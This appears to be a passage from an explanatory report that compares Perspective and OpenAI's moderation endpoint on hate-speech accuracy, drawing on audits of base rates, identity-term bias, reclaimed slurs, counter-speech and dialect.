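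### Accuracy by target group

The audit also compared performance on texts about eight groups that are often targets of hate. It used pinned ROC AUC, a variant that tests the classifier on texts about one group mixed with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset. A low value can mean that the classifier ranks texts about the group badly, or that it scores them higher or lower than comparable texts about other subjects.

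| Group | Perspective, Civil Comments | OpenAI, Civil Comments | Perspective, HateXplain | OpenAI, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Black | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Disabled | 0.95 | 0.83 | – | – |
| Female | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Jewish | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Latinx | 0.98 | 0.87 | – | – |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Muslim | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

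On Civil Comments, both services did worst on comments about LGBTQIA+ and Black people. On HateXplain, OpenAI did best on posts about LGBTQIA+ people, and Perspective did almost as well on those posts as on posts about any other group. These results don't show that either service is generally worse at handling hate against LGBTQIA+ people, because performance depends on which texts are scored.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that across all five services, moderation was less accurate for the LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish groups. But on Civil Comments, Perspective and OpenAI each had their second-highest score for the disabled group, while Google's other service scored 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Some samples were small. Perspective's and OpenAI's best results on Civil Comments, for the Latinx group, rest on 130 comments, compared with 6,170 about women.

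Pinned ROC AUC doesn't measure how many harmless comments about a group a site will flag at a cut-off of 0.7. Two groups with the same value may need different cut-offs to have the same false positive rate. The audit's error rates suggest that the services tend to flag too many harmless texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people.

### A random sample of tweets

The base-rate calculation assumes that error rates measured on a benchmark carry over to ordinary posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested Perspective directly on such posts, using 240,000 tweets drawn at random from those posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators labeled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4 percent of them.

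On average, 0.7 percent of tweets were hateful, and the share was below 2 percent in every sample. The researchers scored the tweets with Perspective's identity attack attribute and measured average precision, also called AUPRC. They did the same on existing academic datasets but did not test OpenAI's endpoint.

| Sample | Hateful tweets | Perspective on academic datasets | Perspective on random tweets |
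|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 0.589 | 0.101 |
| German | 1.0% | 0.536 | 0.188 |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.655 | 0.111 |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.589 | 0.123 |
| India | 1.7% | 0.619 | 0.429 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.441 | 0.086 |

Results were still higher on HateCheck, a set of short sentences that researchers wrote to test known weaknesses of hate speech detectors. Perspective scored 0.951 on it in English, more than nine times its score on random English tweets.

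Much of the drop occurs because harmful content is rare. With its error rates on Civil Comments, Perspective would have a precision of only about 14 percent if 0.7 percent of comments were harmful. Its average precision of 0.101 in English is about 25 times what guessing would achieve, so it does separate hateful tweets from others, but not well enough to make up for there being 249 harmless tweets for every hateful one.

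Perspective had higher average precision in India than in the United States, but hate was three to four times as common in the Indian sample, which raises average precision even if the classifier is no better. Compared with guessing, Perspective did about equally well in both countries. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the Indian result partly to the targets of hate there. In India, 41 percent of hate was about religion, which academic datasets cover well. Across the twelve samples, detection was better where the targets in academic datasets resembled those in real tweets, with a correlation of 0.76.

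Other errors came from offensive tweets that attacked no group, which were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones. On average, they made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, as scored by the best model for that sample, usually Perspective. A classifier can score a swear word aimed at a football referee much like hate. Raising the cut-off doesn't solve this, because these tweets already score near the top.

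The poor result is partly due to how hate is defined. Tonneau and colleagues count attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate, and these made up 66 percent of the hate in the German sample. In ten of the twelve samples, political hate was also overrepresented among the tweets that the best models missed. Under OpenAI's definitions, such attacks are harassment. A site that uses those definitions would count less hate in these tweets and fewer misses.

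The results for single samples are imprecise because the samples contained so few hateful tweets. The Kenyan sample had only 31 among 20,000. The results also cover only one platform on one day. The general pattern is more reliable, since average precision was low for almost every model and sample.

No model in the study had both precision and recall above 50 percent in any sample. The best F1 was 0.47, in India. Perspective still beat the open-source hate detectors in every language except German, where it was narrowly behind. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that Jigsaw designed it to work on new kinds of text, whereas academic models often learn the peculiarities of their datasets.

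The researchers conclude that the models make too many mistakes to remove tweets automatically, and then consider how much human review they would require as a filter. If moderators read the 1 percent of tweets with the highest scores, they would find only 20 to 40 percent of the hate in most languages. Reading the top 10 percent would raise this to between 70 and 90 percent in most samples, but for English, moderators would have to read 5.1 million tweets a day.

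*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reached a similar result using whichever detector, Perspective or an open-source one, performed best in each language. No cut-off gave both high precision and high recall. Of the tweets with the top 0.5 percent of scores, 38 percent were offensive but not hateful. GPT-5.1, a more capable, general-purpose OpenAI model, also achieved high recall only with very low precision. However, GPT-5.1 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and its results are weak evidence of how well omni-moderation performs, because OpenAI trained omni-moderation specifically for this task.

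### Independent tests of omni-moderation

A brief search found no precision and recall figures for omni-moderation on hate or harassment. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) ran the model on tweets, Amazon reviews and articles as part of a broad study of sensitive content in text, images and video. Such a test can show whether the model is useful in general, but hate needs separate results because a model that is good at detecting sexual content may still be bad at detecting hate.

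*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeats an earlier study of hate detectors and compares omni-moderation with OpenAI's older model. Its results varied with the choice of texts and the detectors' cut-offs, so a ranking from one dataset may not hold on another. This is consistent with the 2024 audit, in which Perspective and OpenAI swapped ranks between Civil Comments and HateXplain.

A useful test of the current model would report hate and harassment separately, give the base rate, and use both OpenAI's own flags and a range of cut-offs. There is less evidence on harassment than on hate. The audit's datasets cover hate or general toxicity, HateDay covers only hate, and OpenAI gives its figure of 0.637 for threatening harassment without describing the test texts.

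### Why providers' and auditors' figures differ

The choice of texts and labels has a large effect on measured accuracy. Perspective's ROC AUC, which does not depend on cut-offs or base rates, was 0.972 on Civil Comments but 0.702 on HateXplain. The Civil Comments result matches the 0.97 to 0.99 reported in Jigsaw's model cards, but Jigsaw published that dataset. If any of its texts were also in Perspective's training data, the result is weaker support for the company's claim than it appears. The auditors warn about such overlap in general but do not show that it happened here.

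The measures differ too, since providers report ROC AUC or AUPRC, while the audit also gives error rates at one cut-off. Perspective scored 0.972 out of 1 on Civil Comments, but it missed one harmful comment in five at the audit's cut-off.

Base rates explain most of the remaining gap between good benchmark results and disappointing precision in practice. For a site with few harmful comments, the most useful figure is the false positive rate on its harmless ones. Neither Jigsaw's model cards, as the audit describes them, nor OpenAI's document includes this figure.

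The providers and auditors also tested different models. OpenAI's 0.790 for hate is for omni-moderation, while the audit's 17.1 percent false positive rate is for an earlier model. Omni-moderation may flag fewer harmless news comments, but this can't be confirmed from OpenAI's figures, which include no false positive rate and no results for Civil Comments.

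## Why do harmless sentences that name a group score high?

A harmless sentence such as "I am a gay man" can score high because "gay" appeared so often in abusive training comments that the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Jigsaw and OpenAI have partly corrected this by adding training examples.

### The scores from 2017

In 2017 Wired published a map of toxic commenters, based on Perspective scores, that ranked Vermont as the worst state. Jessamyn West, a librarian there, then typed in sentences of her own to see what the service considered toxic, according to Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017). Jiang (2020), in *A Critical Audit of Accuracy and Demographic Biases within Toxicity Detection Tools*, lists toxicity scores from August 2017 for sentences that begin "I am a", including these:

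| Words before "man" or "woman" | Score with "man" | Score with "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| white | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| black | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gay black | 0.82 | 0.87 |

A site with a cut-off of 0.7 would have flagged "I am a white woman" and all four sentences with "black". The effect of a word depended on the rest of the sentence, since "gay" raised the score of "I am a woman" by 0.24 but that of "I am a black woman" by only 0.02. Majority groups were affected too, with "I am a white man" scoring above "I am a gay man". Engadget's reporter also got 0.95 for "People will die if they kill Obamacare", which names no social group, so words other than group names could also make scores too high.

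Jigsaw told Engadget that Perspective was still a work in progress and that it expected false positives. An unnamed person familiar with Jigsaw explained in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) that comments containing phrases that name a group were very likely to contain swear words or other offensive language too.

### What the training data taught the model

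Jigsaw's own researchers confirmed this explanation. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a research model on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. "Gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but 0.5 percent of all comments. The paper doesn't give counts, but 9.6 percent of its test comments, drawn from the same data, were toxic. If the same share of the training comments was toxic, the counts were roughly as follows.

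| Comments containing | Toxic | Harmless | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 370 | 270 | 58% |
| queer | 37 | 40 | 48% |
| homosexual | 98 | 158 | 38% |
| muslim | 25 | 103 | 19% |
| black | 86 | 681 | 11% |
| feminist | 6 | 58 | 10% |
| Any words | 12,270 | 115,550 | 9.6% |

If the only thing known about one of these comments is that it contains "gay", 58 percent is the right estimate of the chance that it is toxic. The model errs by relying on the word even when the rest of the sentence shows that the comment is harmless. Training did little to correct this because only about 270 of the 127,820 comments were harmless and contained "gay", so the model could misclassify many of them with hardly any effect on its overall accuracy.

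Toxic comments tend to be short, and Dixon and colleagues' models were sensitive to length, so "I am a gay man" resembled abuse in its length as well as in its use of the word "gay".

The counts explain the high scores for "gay" better than those for "black". "I am a black man" scored 0.80 on the live service, but "black" was only slightly more common in toxic comments than elsewhere. The live model also learned from other sites' comments, where the proportions may have been different.

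Prejudiced raters do not seem to have been the main cause. Jigsaw had audited the raters' labels before users found the problem, according to Google's teaching page *Pinpointing the Bias*. A second audit found that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic. Jiang, summarizing Google's course, adds that most of these labels were correct in context. Relabeling the comments would therefore not have helped much, and the model needed more examples of people mentioning these groups in ordinary ways.

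### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues took such examples from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5 percent were indeed not toxic. They added 4,620 passages in all, enough to bring the share of toxic examples for each overrepresented term down to the average for texts of the same length. By the estimates above, and ignoring length, "gay" alone needed about 3,200.

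They tested the repair on 77,000 sentences built from templates, half of them toxic. A harmless template was "I am a [group] person, ask me anything", and a toxic one was "I hate all [group]". For each identity term they calculated how far the false positive rate was from the overall rate, and added up the differences:

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPRₜ is the false positive rate for sentences containing term t. The sum fell from 74.1 to 52.9. With about 50 terms, the sum for a single model cannot exceed about 50, so these figures probably combine the ten models that the researchers trained of each kind. If so, the average difference fell from about 15 percentage points to 11.

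Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead gave a sum of 77.7, slightly worse than no repair, so the improvement came from the choice of passages and not from having more data. The repair hardly changed ROC AUC on ordinary comments (0.960 before, 0.959 after). It also lowered the corresponding sum for false negatives from 36.7 to 30.7, so misses did not become more uneven across terms.

### Measuring bias with three ROC AUCs

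The template test used one cut-off, and a different cut-off could have given a different result. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore proposed measures that need no cut-off. They replaced pinned ROC AUC, the team's earlier measure, which is unreliable when the share of toxic comments differs between groups. (The 2024 audit of five services still used it.)

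The new measures divide texts into those about a group and all the others, which the paper calls the background. Each measure is a ROC AUC, but they differ in which of these two sets the toxic and harmless texts come from.

| Measure | Toxic text from | Harmless text from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The model confuses toxic and harmless texts about the group |
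| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The background | The group | Harmless texts about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The group | The background | Toxic texts about the group score too low, so misses are likely |

Borkan and colleagues used the same templates to compare Perspective's first live toxicity model with its sixth version, which included the repair. These are the BPSN values:

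| Word in the sentence | Version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored above a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. But the subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was 0.98, so among sentences containing the word, the model nearly always ranked the toxic ones higher. A site could have separated these toxic sentences from the harmless ones with a higher cut-off for that word, but no single cut-off would have worked for all sentences.

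The repair lowered the scores of harmless sentences containing "gay" enough to put most of them below the toxic ones, but they still usually scored higher than other harmless sentences. Another of the paper's measures, the average equality gap, compares harmless texts about a group with other harmless texts. By this measure, a harmless sentence containing "gay" scored above a harmless sentence from the background about 98 percent of the time in version 1 and about 97 percent of the time in version 6. A site with a low cut-off would therefore still have flagged far more of these sentences than other harmless ones.

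Results on real comments were less encouraging. Jigsaw had people mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 comments from Civil Comments. Version 6 was better than version 1 for most groups on comments of less than 100 characters, but the two versions differed little on all comments together. Scores for comments about Black people were among the most skewed towards toxicity, although "black" had shown no problem in the templates. Short comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Borkan and colleagues note that the repair, which was based on a list of words, had added no harmless examples for these groups.

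### Later tests of Perspective

Retyping the 2017 sentences was an unreliable way to check the repair. ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* reported in April 2018 that Perspective's public demo was showing lower scores for everything, without a fundamental change to the model. Such a change lowers the score for "I am a gay black woman" even if it stays just as far above the scores for comparable sentences. Jiang queried the service itself in 2020 and found that some of the 2017 sentences had clearly improved, but the overall pattern was much the same.

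AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* describes a more systematic check with 198 phrases in English, French and German. The phrases differed mainly in how the writers described themselves. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 0.32, while the same sentence with "a French man" scored 0.03. AlgorithmWatch doesn't give the model version or the date of its queries.

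A cut-off of 0.7 would flag neither comment. But a newspaper that followed Jigsaw's advice to spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7 would delay the Black woman's comment and not the French man's.

In German, naming a group could also push a harmless sentence past a threshold of 0.7. A sentence offering "my story, as a gay man" scored 0.30 in English, 0.71 in German and 0.05 in French. AlgorithmWatch thinks the scores probably differ because each language had different training data.

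Relying on single words also makes a classifier easy to fool. AlgorithmWatch replaced the "d" in "Your comment is stupid and wrong" with a Roman numeral that looks the same, and the score fell from 0.93 to 0.24.

### OpenAI's black blankets

OpenAI had the same problem with its first moderation model. Markov and colleagues report that early versions classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence and gave high hate scores to both "I hate black cats!" and "I hate black people!" The model also tended to classify "all immigrants." as hate, and 17 of the 21 training examples they found with that phrase were hateful. Even the "#" sign raised hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The model had learned which words and symbols tended to occur in hateful texts, whether or not they named a group.

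To correct this, OpenAI wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with group names such as "Latino" to make hateful examples, and with objects such as "black blanket" to make harmless ones. OpenAI wanted to teach the model that an insulting adjective and a group name are hateful only in combination.

This differs from Jigsaw's repair, which added harmless texts about the groups. The blanket example shows the model that "black" can be harmless, but "Latino" doesn't also name a color or an object. If the group names appeared only in hateful templates, the new data could even have strengthened the link between "Latino" and hate. The paper's examples include no harmless sentence about a group, though the full set may have contained some.

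Adding 69,000 of these synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones raised AUPRC for hate on OpenAI's production traffic from 0.417 to 0.551. This is a substantial improvement in detecting hate, but it does not measure bias, because a model can find more hate and still overrate harmless sentences about gay people. Markov and colleagues say that the templates reduced the bias "to some degree" but give no figure, and they acknowledge that "gay" could still raise the hate score. These findings apply to the 2022 model, not to omni-moderation.

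### Swapping one group for another

In 2024 the *Lost in Moderation* audit also tested Perspective and OpenAI's older model for this bias. Hartmann and colleagues swapped the words in 34 pairs, such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian", without changing the rest of the sentence. They subtracted the score with the minority term from the score with the majority term, so a negative result means the minority term scored higher. Averaged over all five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, a difference of −0.06.

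The test used 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain, a set of real posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people showed the strongest bias in every sample and on every service. The average for "gay" was −0.24, compared with −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". A difference of 0.24 would raise a harmless sentence from 0.5 to 0.74, above a cut-off of 0.7. Terms for Latinx people usually scored lower than "white". OpenAI's older model seemed the least biased of the five services across groups and datasets.

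The differences were mostly larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A hateful sentence already scores close to 1, so a group name cannot add much.

Part of the result for LGBTQIA+ terms may come from the audit's choice to compare most of them, including "gay", with "straight". "Straight" has many uses unrelated to sexuality, and in Borkan and colleagues' test of Perspective, harmless sentences containing it scored lower than other harmless sentences, while those containing "heterosexual" scored higher. The audit did compare "homosexual" with "heterosexual".

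Swapping words in real posts can also produce nonsense. One HateXplain post complains that Muslim immigration is harming Christians, and after the swap it complains that Christian immigration is harming Christians. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) warns that unrealistic sentences can mislead a fairness test. The templates avoid this problem, but they are much simpler than real posts.

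### Which words caused the false positives

The auditors also used SHAP, which hides words in different combinations and measures how the score changes, to look for the words responsible for individual mistakes. Two auditors then took a random 5 percent of the false positives from HateXplain and ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written sentences, and sorted these 928 sentences by cause. A "neutral mention" is a harmless sentence flagged because it names a group. A "descriptive" sentence reports on a hateful or political subject without endorsing hate.

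| Service | Neutral mentions | Descriptive sentences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15% | 12% |
| Perspective | 6% | 16% |
| Amazon | 20% | 16% |
| Google Natural Language | 18% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 9% |

These are shares of each service's false positives, not of all harmless sentences. Google's other service flagged 77 percent of the harmless posts in HateXplain, so its 18 percent represents far more neutral mentions than Amazon's 20 percent. OpenAI and Perspective are easier to compare because both wrongly flagged a little over 40 percent of those posts, so OpenAI's older model probably flagged neutral mentions about twice as often as Perspective. The exact ratio is uncertain because the 928 mistakes are spread over five services. Hartmann and colleagues write that Perspective had fewer problems with both kinds of sentence, but their figures support this only for neutral mentions.

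OpenAI's model had the smallest differences between groups in the word-swap test, but neutral mentions made up a larger share of its false positives than of Perspective's. Both results are possible because a word-swap test detects unequal treatment of groups, not overreaction to all of them. The words that contributed most to the OpenAI model's false positives on ToxiGen included "muslim" and "christians". If both words raise the score by similar amounts, swapping them changes little, and the model looks unbiased even though it flags harmless sentences about either religion.

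### Should every group get the same scores?

The case against equal scores is that some groups attract more abuse. In the comments that Borkan and colleagues studied, 8 percent of all comments were toxic, compared with 15 percent of those about men, 21 percent of those about transgender people and 28 percent of those about gay and lesbian people. A mention of gay people is therefore some evidence that an ambiguous comment is toxic, and a calibrated score should reflect that.

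But this does not justify a high score for a plainly harmless sentence. Slides published by the conference organizer Data Council show a toxicity score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." This sentence contains no abuse, however common abuse of gay people is elsewhere. It is reasonable to expect equal scores for sentences like this and for the templates.

In other sentences, swapping the group changes the meaning. "Women belong in the kitchen" repeats an old argument for keeping women out of public life, while "men belong in the kitchen" is more likely to be a joke or a complaint about housework. A classifier that gave both the same score would miss a difference that most readers understand. The audit used mostly short, explicit sentences to avoid such cases.

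Equal error rates are a different demand, and they conflict with equal precision. Jiang describes the same conflict over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica objected that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier generally can't satisfy both sides. With base rate b, recall r, precision q and false positive rate f,

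f = r × [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − q) / q].

Suppose a moderation service has 80 percent recall and 60 percent precision, both for comments about gay and lesbian people and for comments in general. If 28 percent of comments about gay and lesbian people are toxic, and 8 percent of comments in general, the service must flag about 21 percent of harmless comments about gay and lesbian people but only 5 percent of harmless comments in general. If it has the same recall but a false positive rate of 10 percent for both, about 76 percent of its flags on comments about gay and lesbian people will be correct, compared with 41 percent of its flags in general.

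If a flag removes a comment, equal false positive rates are a better goal than equal precision. Under equal precision, someone who writes harmlessly about being gay is more likely to lose a comment because other people write abuse about gay people. Raising the cut-off for comments that mention gay people would correct this but let through more abuse of them. A better model reduces the conflict between the two goals, because with perfect precision the false positive rate is zero for every group. Dixon and colleagues' repair was a small step in that direction, since it made the rates of both false positives and misses more even across groups.

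The same bias can have a different effect if a site uses the scores differently. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. Comments containing "gay" then appear sooner, while other comments wait longer. If the site publishes all reviewed comments together, the bias may not harm commenters at all.

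## How do they treat reclaimed slurs, dialect and counter-speech?

Both services often flag reclaimed slurs and counter-speech because the text contains offensive words, while the context that makes them harmless is either missing or hard for a model to detect. Most of the best-known evidence on dialect concerns academic models rather than Perspective or OpenAI's endpoint.

### Why these texts are hard

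A gay man who greets his friends with an anti-gay slur and a stranger who shouts it at them may use the same words. Both services score the text without knowing who wrote it, so the two messages get the same score. Suppose 30 percent of the people who post a certain sentence mean it as abuse. The best possible score is then 0.3, and any cut-off will either flag the harmless 70 percent or miss the abusive 30 percent. More training can't bring the error rate for that sentence below 30 percent.

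Counter-speech is a different problem, because its purpose is usually clear from the text. "It is disgusting to call immigrants vermin" contains both an insult and the writer's rejection of it, so a classifier that flags the sentence does so even though its input included the information needed to classify it correctly.

Errors on dialect can start with the people who label the training data. African-American English includes expressions that sound ruder to outsiders than to its speakers. If raters mark such expressions as toxic, a model will learn to do the same.

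*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on research into "mock impoliteness", friendly insults that help LGBTQ people cope with hostility. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the study found that an earlier version of Perspective systematically over-flagged LGBTQ communities and counter-speech. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes a similar result for large language models, which routinely mislabeled queer and non-binary people's reclaimed slurs as harmful.

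Jigsaw's raters, who didn't know who was speaking, could mark a drag queen's insult as toxic for rudeness alone, even if it was unlikely to make her friends leave the conversation.

### Perspective's results on HateCheck

HateCheck, the set of test sentences on which Perspective did much better than on random tweets, also includes harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose what to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organizations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried about counter-speech. One said that people quote others to call them out, "but that will get picked up by the system".

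Five annotators judged each sentence, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed with the intended label. That left 3,728 sentences, including these groups:

| Type of sentence | Correct label | Sentences | Perspective was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 144 | 66.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 81 | 28.4% |
| Dehumanizing statements about a group | Hateful | 140 | 98.6% |
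| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 173 | 15.6% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Harmless | 141 | 18.4% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 133 | 3.8% |
| Harmless swearing | Harmless | 100 | 98.0% |

Perspective flagged 72 percent of the reclaimed slurs and 66 percent of the hateful ones, so a flag on these sentences was no evidence that a slur was hateful. It also flagged 84 percent of the sentences that quoted hate in order to condemn it. Calling a quoted statement "deeply hurtful" barely lowered the chance of a flag.

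Perspective seems to have reacted to the combination of a group's name and words of attack. "No [group] deserves to die" contains both, and the "No" that reverses its meaning made almost no difference. Swear words alone did not cause the errors, since Perspective correctly classified 98 percent of the harmless sentences that contained them.

A classifier can also do well on the harmless sentences by flagging very little. SiftNinja, another commercial product in the test, correctly classified 96 percent of the negated sentences and about 80 percent of the counter-speech, but it caught only 10 percent of the dehumanizing statements. Raising Perspective's cut-off would similarly spare more reclaimed slurs but miss more hateful ones, and Perspective was already missing a third of those.

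These figures are for Perspective in 2020, at one cut-off. Most of the sentences come from templates and are about nine words long. The 133 negated sentences, for example, probably come from only 19 templates, each repeated for seven groups. Results for whole comments could be better or worse, but these sentences should have been easy to classify, because people readily agreed about them.

### African-American English

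*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that typical features of African-American English were associated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used hate speech datasets. It also reports that models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African-American English or its author identified as African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labeled tweets.

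Sap and colleagues found the twofold difference in models they trained themselves, though it is often taken as a finding about commercial moderation. They tried Perspective on only a few example phrases. Jigsaw used different comments and raters, so Perspective's bias could be larger or smaller. The same cause could well have produced bias in Perspective, since Jigsaw's raters also judged comments without knowing who had written them.

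*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis* (2024) tested Perspective directly. In one example, Perspective gave a sentence protesting against police killings a higher toxicity score when it used the n-word than when it used "African-Americans". The two versions differ in a slur but not in grammar, so the comparison is better evidence about slurs than about dialect. A cleaner test of dialect would score the same statement in African-American English and in standard English, with no slurs or swear words in either version.

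None of these studies covers omni-moderation, so they leave open how OpenAI's current model treats the dialect.

### How much they contribute to false positives

*Lost in Moderation* sorted 928 false positives by cause, which also gives a rough idea of how often such texts lead to mistakes. This part of the study ran between July and August 2024. The table shows shares of each service's false positives, and the OpenAI figures are for the model before omni-moderation.

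| Service | Counter-speech | Reclaimed slurs | Dialect | Other harmless slurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6% | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| Perspective | 9% | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Amazon | 9% | 6% | 7% | 16% |
| Google Natural Language | 9% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 4% | 6% | 16% |

Perspective's zero for reclaimed slurs may only reflect how the auditors sorted the sentences. To call a slur reclaimed, they had to decide that the writer belonged to the group, which a short post often doesn't reveal. If they were unsure, they could put the sentence under other harmless slurs. The two columns together come to 23 percent for both OpenAI and Perspective. The auditors' agreement was substantial but far from perfect (Cohen's kappa of 0.61), and with fewer than 200 sentences per service on average, differences of a few points could be chance.

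The 9 percent for Perspective is a share of its mistakes, so it is compatible with Perspective flagging 82 to 84 percent of the counter-speech in HateCheck. Counter-speech may be rare in the audit's datasets. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Mihaljević and Steffen, in which Perspective detected antisemitism only at a very basic level and often misclassified legitimate replies to it as hateful.

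Fiction raises a related problem, because a story can describe harm without endorsing it. In a study that Hartmann and colleagues summarize, Mahomed and colleagues (2024) had GPT write 3,309 synopses for 100 popular American television shows and ran them through OpenAI's moderation, which flagged a substantial portion, at rates that varied by genre. The audit counts this as over-moderation. That is fair from a screenwriter's point of view, but OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or injury, so a flag on the plot of a crime series can be correct under OpenAI's policy. A writing tool could avoid many such flags by ignoring the violence category, but a site that wants to catch hate can't ignore the hate category to protect counter-speech.

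### Three hundred texts judged by the groups concerned

The most recent tests use texts judged by members of the groups that the slurs target. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 texts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and the b-word (used against women). Just under half came from Twitter, and most of the rest came from DynaHate, a dataset built to improve hate detectors. Six people judged each text with the n-word or the f-word, and nine judged each text with the b-word. The researchers recruited the judges through networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and don't claim that these judges represent their communities.

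Each annotator judged whether a moderation model should report the text as hate speech, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not. The researchers compared the share of annotators who said yes with Perspective's identity attack score. The table gives the average gap between that share and the score.

| Slur | Gap if the author is a member | Gap if the author is an outsider |
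|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Perspective gave every text containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40. Its scores for this slur were fairly close to what Black annotators wanted when the writer was not Black, but very far from it when the writer was. Its score for a tweet that used the word for somebody who had "DOUBLED DOWN" was 0.73 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported the tweet if a Black author had written it. By the same measure, Perspective's score was 0.70 too high for a remark about smoking 20 "f*gs" at once, where the word is British slang for cigarettes.

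Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective is calibrated to assume the speaker is an outsider, but they treat its scores as calibrated probabilities, which the scores are not. The annotators mostly reported outsiders more often than insiders, so scores that run high in general will tend to be closer to the judgments about outsiders. Generally high scores may therefore explain part of the pattern, though this explanation doesn't help a Black user whose post a site hides.

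*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared Perspective with its possible successors on the same 300 texts. A text counted as derogatory if its identity attack score was above 0.7. The annotators' majority vote classed about 59 percent of the texts as reclaimed uses, and Perspective was no more accurate than a program that called every text reclaimed. On the n-word, almost every system in the study agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance.

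The paper also reports labels and written reasons from omni-moderation, but these are hard to accept as results from OpenAI's endpoint because OpenAI's guide doesn't list written explanations among the contents of a moderation result. Chance and Chang mention an "integrated configuration", which may mean the newer option of getting moderation scores in the same call that generates a reply. If so, a general language model wrote the labels and reasons, and they are not evidence about the moderation model.

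The comparison of scores is more useful, because the endpoint does return scores for hate and harassment. Chance and Chang plotted them against the share of annotators who considered each text derogatory. Many reclaimed uses scored higher than that share, while many derogatory texts, especially those with the b-word, scored near zero for hate and low for harassment. Omni-moderation thus seems to make both kinds of error on these texts. The paper doesn't count the errors at any cut-off, so readers can't calculate a false positive rate from the plot. If the scores came from the integrated call, they may reflect the researchers' instructions as well as the text.

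The human labels are also cruder than they look. Annotators could label a use as pride, camaraderie or neither, and Chance and Chang counted "neither" as derogatory. But one text containing the b-word was about an actual dog, a use that is neither reclaimed nor derogatory. Annotators were also told to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, which a moderation service can't assume for every post.

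OpenAI's endpoint does not accept instructions to allow reclaimed slurs, but ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, does. When Chance and Chang added a sentence allowing them to ShieldGemma's policy, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory uses. For the n-word, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, so the new sentence worked much like a higher cut-off for that slur.

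### Would people do any better?

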